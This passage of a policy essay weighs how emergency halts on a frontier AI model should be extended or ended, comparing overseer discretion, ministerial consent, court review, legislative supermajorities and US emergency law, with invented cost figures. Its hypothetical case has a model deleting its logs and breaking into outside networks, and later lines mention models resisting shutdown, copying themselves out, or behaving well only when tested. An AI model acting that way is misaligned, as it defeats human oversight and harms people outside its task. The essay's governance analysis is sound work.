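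Suppose each further month of a halt costs $200 million and lifting it too soon would do $10 billion of harm. The halt is then worth continuing if the chance that the danger persists is above 2%. In the table, which uses only invented figures, the overseer and the developer both become less worried over time, but the overseer starts more worried.

| Time since the order | Overseer's estimate of *p* | Expected harm | Developer's estimate of *p* | Expected harm |
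|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | 20% | $2 billion | 10% | $1 billion |
| Day 30 | 5% | $500 million | 1% | $100 million |
| Day 90 | 1% | $100 million | 0.2% | $20 million |

On day 3 both sides would continue the halt, and on day 90 both would end it. On day 30 they disagree, and both estimates are reasonable, so the default decides the outcome. If the halt lapses unless they agree to extend it, the model goes back online, but if it continues unless they agree to lift it, the model stays off.

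An unnecessary month costs $200 million and a premature ending costs $10 billion, so continuing looks like the better default for a single month. But the default applies again each month, and 50 unnecessary months cost as much as one premature ending. Emergency measures can last much longer than that. POGO, a watchdog group, counts more than 40 US national emergencies still in force, the oldest from 1979.

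People will also disagree about *D*. When Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, it was in effect arguing that *D* was small, because suspending one model prevents little harm if people can switch to another. If *D* is $1 billion, the halt is worth continuing only when *p* is above 20%. If *D* is $100 billion, a chance of 0.2% is enough. An overseer that imagines a large enough catastrophe can therefore justify a permanent halt. Toomey made the same complaint about lending programs and future panics. The law could limit this problem by requiring evidence about the particular model and a comparison of the harm with what people can already do using the models still on sale.

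### Should the overseer decide alone?

The overseer will usually know the most, because its staff will have run the tests and seen the developer's records. They could lift a halt on the day a repair works. But they would be judging their own earlier decision. Lifting a halt after a week may look like an admission that it was unnecessary, and keeping it gives the overseer leverage over the developer in other disputes.

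In the United States, the president might influence the overseer's decision. According to Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas would therefore give much of the work to a private body whose board members serve staggered terms of more than four years and can be removed only by the board. But he expects the government agency supervising that body to handle violations serious enough to warrant suspending a model already in use. The president could dismiss that agency's head, so the official who could suspend a model would lack the protection Thomas proposes for the board.

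Giving the board that power would create a legal problem. A Cato Institute commentary describes a case where a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through an expedited process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. If a court took the same view of an AI body, the body might have to wait for a government review before stopping a dangerous model. The commentary recommends that a decision to suspend a model either stay with a federal agency or take effect only after prompt, independent agency review. Leaving the decision with an agency seems better for an emergency order, because even a prompt review could take longer than the incident.

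### Consent from an elected government

A long halt could affect hospitals, military operations or trade negotiations, and an overseer made up of AI specialists may be poorly placed to weigh those effects. An elected government can weigh them, and voters can punish it for a bad decision. That is the best argument for requiring a minister or cabinet secretary to consent to each extension. Mnuchin was unelected but answered to an elected president.

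The 2020 rule failed because it allowed Mnuchin to end the programs by doing nothing. Voters also had little power to hold him accountable by then, since they had already rejected the president he served. An official who is about to leave office can refuse an extension and leave the consequences to his successor.

Requiring officials to give written reasons would help somewhat. It would not have stopped Mnuchin, who gave reasons in his letter, but it would make it harder for an official to let a halt lapse unnoticed. A stronger rule would let the overseer ask a court to keep the halt in force if the official refused to extend it, so that neither of them made the final decision.

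### Approval by a court

Courts are harder to lobby than ministers, and judges have to hear both sides and explain their decisions. ARI would make the government go to court within 72 hours of an order. The Cato Institute commentary suggests further rules for such reviews, including fixed deadlines, a designated federal court, and a decision by Congress on whether a model can run with interim safeguards during an appeal.

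A court may answer a different question from the one the overseer faces. ARI would require substantial evidence of severe harm that is present or imminent. On day 30 in the example, the overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is still dangerous, which is high enough to justify another month. A judge could reasonably find that a danger that has probably passed is not imminent. Another judge might defer to the overseer's experts and approve almost any request. Congress could make the result more predictable by telling judges to weigh the remaining risk against the burden of another month of emergency measures, though many judges would be uncomfortable putting a figure on either.

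A court also considers a case only when someone brings it. Unless the law requires the overseer to return to court at regular intervals, a judge who upholds a halt on day 10 may never see the test results from day 60.

### A vote in the legislature

In 2004, Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed that any long emergency following a terrorist attack should need the legislature's approval, by increasingly large majorities as time passed. The executive could act alone for a week, or at most two if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the vote, the following two 70%, and every later extension 80%. In the 100-seat US Senate, 41 senators could end an emergency at the 60% stage by voting against an extension, and 21 could at the 80% stage.

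Ackerman worried that a governing party could renew an emergency indefinitely by simple majority, and that the public would come to see the emergency as normal. France later became an example when it declared a 12-day state of emergency after the 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris and kept renewing it for about two years, according to a Temple University law journal's blog. South Africa's constitution already had a simple version of Ackerman's rule, requiring a 60% vote for every extension after the first.

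Ackerman opposed a fixed limit on how long an emergency could last. Poland's constitution allowed a 90-day emergency and one 60-day extension, and he thought officials would be tempted to break the law if the danger lasted longer. Under his plan, an overwhelming majority of legislators could extend the emergency again if the threat continued. He also wanted opposition parties to hold most of the seats on the committees overseeing the emergency and to have immediate access to government documents. Legislators who hear only from the executive cannot judge whether an extension is necessary.

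Ackerman's restart rule is stricter than anything in the AI proposals. After an emergency ended, the majority needed to declare a new one would fall gradually, on the same schedule as it had risen. A government that could not get 80% for an extension could not avoid the vote by letting the emergency lapse and declaring another the next day. The rule would also prevent the string of 72-hour orders that ARI's plan may allow. But it could make it very hard to respond to a new, unrelated incident a week after the first halt ended, unless the law treated each model or incident separately.

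The rising majorities fit an AI halt less well. Ackerman mainly wanted to limit detention without the usual evidence, so his thresholds protect detainees, who tend to have little political influence, whereas in an AI case they would protect a developer, which may have a great deal. The thresholds also rise regardless of the evidence. If a fault took seven months to find, the overseer would need 80% of the vote to keep the model off by then, even if the danger had not changed since the first week.

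The idea seems better suited to the overseer's emergency authority as a whole. Congress could require a larger majority each time it renewed that authority and leave individual orders to a body that can look at test results. That would keep Ackerman's protection against permanent emergency government without asking legislators to vote on whether a particular repair had worked.

### How Congress lost its power to end emergencies

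Under Ackerman's plan, an emergency ends if legislators do nothing. A US national emergency continues until the president lets it lapse or someone ends it, which Congress has found very difficult to do.

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act after a Senate committee, set up to study an emergency declared in 1950, found that four emergencies were still in force. The original Act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) explains that the Act also set deadlines for committees and floor votes so that opponents could not keep a resolution from reaching a vote.

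In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the House could not overrule a decision to let a man stay in the country. Such "legislative vetoes" were unconstitutional because they changed the law without following the Constitution's procedure, which requires a measure to pass both houses and go to the president for signature, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha*. A concurrent resolution ending an emergency passes both houses but does not go to the president, so Congress amended the National Emergencies Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

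The amendment's sponsor, Senator Charles Mathias, did not expect it to matter much. He said that if Congress and the president disagreed, they would reach the same impasse with either kind of resolution. Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto!!* (2026) takes the opposite view, that *Chadha* destroyed a bargain in which Congress gave the executive discretionary power but could take it back.

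The events of 2019 mostly support Legal Planet. President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border in February, and Congress voted to end it, by 245 to 182 in the House and 59 to 41 in the Senate. Under the original Act, those votes would have ended the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Congress tried again that autumn, and the Senate's override vote fell seven short. A few members may have opposed the president only because they knew he would win, so the votes might have been closer under the old rule. Even so, it is hard to agree with Mathias that the change made no practical difference.

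By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law, ending the COVID-19 emergency in 2023. Congress rarely overrides vetoes. It overrode one of the ten that Trump issued in his first term, and in January 2026 the House failed to override his vetoes of two bills that had passed unanimously, according to KSL's *Republican-led House fails to override Trump vetoes*.

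The deadlines have not been reliable either. The Act requires that each house "shall meet to consider a vote" every six months (GovInfo), but Congress has treated these votes as optional, according to the Congressional Research Service. Each house can also change its own rules. In 2021 the House suspended the fast-track procedure for resolutions on the COVID-19 emergency. The Senate voted 48 to 47 to end that emergency in March 2022, but the House took no action. In February 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson tried to use a rule change to prevent a vote on the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada. Some Republicans rebelled, and the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency, AP (2026) reported, but the resolution still needed the Senate's approval and Trump's signature.

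Congress can also pass a resolution whose legal effect is disputed. In June 2026 the House voted 215 to 208 for a concurrent resolution to limit Trump's war powers in Iran. *House votes to limit Trump’s Iran war powers in remarkable rebuke* (DeChalus, Ferris and Kim, 2026) reports that a Democratic aide who had worked on the resolution thought it would be binding, but that concurrent resolutions lack the force of law according to the Senate's website. The Senate adopted it 50 to 48 later that month. The White House said it had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026).

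A sunset clause avoids most of this difficulty, because the measures end if Congress does nothing, leaving the president no bill to veto. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* (Aftergood, 2019) describes the ARTICLE ONE Act, which would have ended each new emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. A June 2026 draft from the Office of Rep. Roy (2026) would require both a presidential order and a new law for each renewal.

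If Congress gave itself the right to cancel an AI overseer's emergency halt on a model by concurrent resolution, a court would probably strike the provision down. If it relied on ordinary legislation, it would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto of a president who supported the halt. An end date in the original law would give Congress real control, but if Congress deadlocked, the halt would lapse and the model would be released whether or not most members thought it was safe.

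### One halt at days 3, 30 and 90

In a hypothetical case, a developer's model, working inside customers' computer systems, deletes its activity logs and breaks into two outside networks. The overseer orders it offline that evening. On day 3, nobody knows why the model did this. By day 30, the developer has retrained the model, which now misbehaves in only a few of the overseer's tests. By day 90, neither the overseer nor outside testers can reproduce the problem.

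This example uses the estimates of danger from the earlier table and assumes for now that everyone is honest. Its consent rule uses 30-day terms, which do not come from any of the proposals. In the Ackerman version, the overseer can act alone for one week, and each later vote authorizes the emergency measures for two months.

| Arrangement | Day 3 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer decides alone | Halt continues | Halt continues | Overseer lifts it |
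| Commerce Secretary must consent to extensions | First term still running | Halt lapses unless he consents | Overseer does not ask for more time, so it lapses |
| Court must approve, under ARI's plan | Overseer must file by the end of the day | Depends on the ruling or the court's deadline | Overseer can withdraw the order; no set date for a new review |
| Legislature must approve, under Ackerman's plan | Overseer's first week | Continues if a majority approved it by day 7 | Continues only if 60% approved it around day 67, and the overseer has not lifted it |
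| Halt continues until the president or a new law ends it | Halt continues | Halt continues | President can lift it on the overseer's advice |

The model stays off on day 3 under every arrangement, provided the overseer files its court papers in time. On day 30, if the Secretary believes the developer's estimate of 1%, he will let the halt lapse to save $200 million. By the overseer's estimate, letting it lapse creates $500 million of expected harm. Nobody can tell on day 30 which estimate is right, so it matters whose estimate the law treats as decisive.

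The legislature votes by day 7, before anyone understands the incident, and its approval lasts until about day 67. If the developer repaired the model in the third week, only the overseer could lift the halt before the next vote. Shorter terms would let the legislature consider newer evidence, but members would vote on the same model every few weeks, probably with less attention each time.

### When an official has another motive

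Now suppose the overseer wants to keep its power over the developer. On day 90 it still believes *p* is 1% but reports 3%. The expected harm becomes $300 million, which appears to justify another month. If the overseer decides alone, nobody can stop it. An official who must consent could refuse, but he would rely on the overseer's figures, and the public would blame him if another incident followed. A court could more easily catch the exaggeration, because the developer can produce its own test results and question the overseer's experts. Under Ackerman's plan, the overseer would have needed 60% of the vote three weeks earlier, from legislators who could see its documents.

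If the halt lapsed anyway, the overseer could simply issue another one. A restart rule that required new evidence would prevent that.

Next, suppose the overseer is honest, but the Commerce Secretary used to work for the developer and hopes to return. On day 30 he wants the model back online, even though he privately accepts the overseer's estimate. If extending the halt requires his consent, he can let it lapse and say the evidence was unclear. If the overseer could decide alone, it could resist him, unless he persuaded the president to dismiss its head. A president could also lift the halt under a rule like the National Emergencies Act, which places no check on an executive that wants to end an emergency too soon.

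A court could also resist him, but only if the case reached it. ARI says an order lapses unless "the government" petitions a court, but doesn't say which official files the petition. Many federal agencies depend on the Justice Department to represent them, so the developer's friends in government might be able to end a halt by letting the filing deadline pass. The overseer should probably have its own lawyers and the right to file the petition itself.

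Ackerman's plan does worst here if the halt lasts, because extending it requires increasingly large majorities. By day 67 the developer would need 41 friendly senators to get its model back, and by the 80% stage it would need only 21. The large majorities restrain a power-hungry overseer, but they also make it easier for a well-connected developer to block an extension.

An overseer that wants to keep its power needs an outside check on extending a halt, while an official close to the developer needs a check on ending one. The 2020 rule had a check only on extension. That made sense if the main danger was the Fed lending for too long, but it didn't protect against a Treasury Secretary who wanted to stop too soon.

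### Where the comparison with lending fails

Letting an AI halt expire protects different people than ending the 2020 lending programs did. When those programs expired, the government withdrew help, which protected taxpayers from losses and private lenders from public competition, at some risk to borrowers and the workers who depended on them. When an AI halt expires, a private company may resume an activity that could be dangerous. This protects the developer and its customers, but part of the risk falls on people who have never used the model. The 2020 arguments for a firm end date therefore apply to an AI halt only if the public can also withstand the harm from a mistake.

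Ending emergency measures too early may also be harder to reverse with AI than with lending. If the bond market had frozen again, the Fed might have calmed investors with another announcement. An overseer can order a model offline a second time, but it cannot undo a cyberattack and may not be able to recover stolen copies of the model. This is a reason to put more weight on *D* for some AI incidents than for most lending programs.

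Other differences favour letting a halt expire. A halt takes away a company's right to sell its product, whereas nobody had a right to a loan from the Fed. The overseer should therefore have to justify itself in a way that Mnuchin did not. The overseer can also test a model while it is offline, but the Fed had no comparable way to test whether a market would survive another panic. If the tests are good and the developer gives full access, the chance of danger can fall quickly enough for a halt to be short. The results are much less useful if the model can recognise a test and behave well during it.

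The courts would also treat the parties differently. A halted developer could easily show an injury, but members of the public who feared the model would struggle to show one, as would a county that hoped to borrow from the Fed. Lawsuits would therefore mostly come from people who wanted a halt to end, and only the overseer would argue in court for continuing it. This is another reason not to let a minister decide whether the overseer appears in court.

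There would also be little market evidence. Economists could look at bond spreads after Mnuchin's letter for a rough idea of how investors saw the risk. A developer's share price might rise when a halt ended, but that would mostly reflect what the halt was costing the company and very little of the danger to everyone else.

### Dividing the powers

These differences suggest a division of powers that does not copy the 2020 rule. Nobody has proposed this exact combination, though parts of it come from ARI, the Cato commentary and Ackerman.

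The overseer could impose a halt of a few days on its own, because nobody else can act as fast. To extend the halt, it would need approval from a designated court, which could grant 30 days at a time. If the overseer filed its request on time, the halt would stay in force while the judge considered it, up to a fixed limit. The government could argue for or against an extension in court and present evidence about costs that the overseer had overlooked, but it could not end the halt by staying silent.

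The overseer could lift a halt early if it published its reasons, and a developer with important new evidence could ask the court to lift it. Developers would have to keep providing access during a halt. After a halt ended, the overseer would need new evidence or a judge's advance permission to impose another on the same model, but it would not need a new law. Congress would decide every few years whether to renew the emergency power itself, and would fund the overseer for that whole period.

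The default could also change with time. If the court's deadline passed without a ruling, the model might return for a limited group of customers under close monitoring, instead of going straight back to general use. In the invented case, limited release might cut the harm of ending the restriction too early from $10 billion to $1 billion, and the monthly cost of the restriction from $200 million to $50 million. At the overseer's day-30 estimate of 5%, limited release would cost about $100 million for the month, half in expected harm and half in lost business, compared with $200 million for a full halt and $500 million for full release.

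This compromise works only if the monitoring is effective. A model that had resisted shutdown or copied itself to outside computers might do as much damage with a hundred customers as with a million. In such cases, limiting the number of customers would hardly reduce *D*, and the better default would be to keep the model offline while a second judge handled the overdue request.
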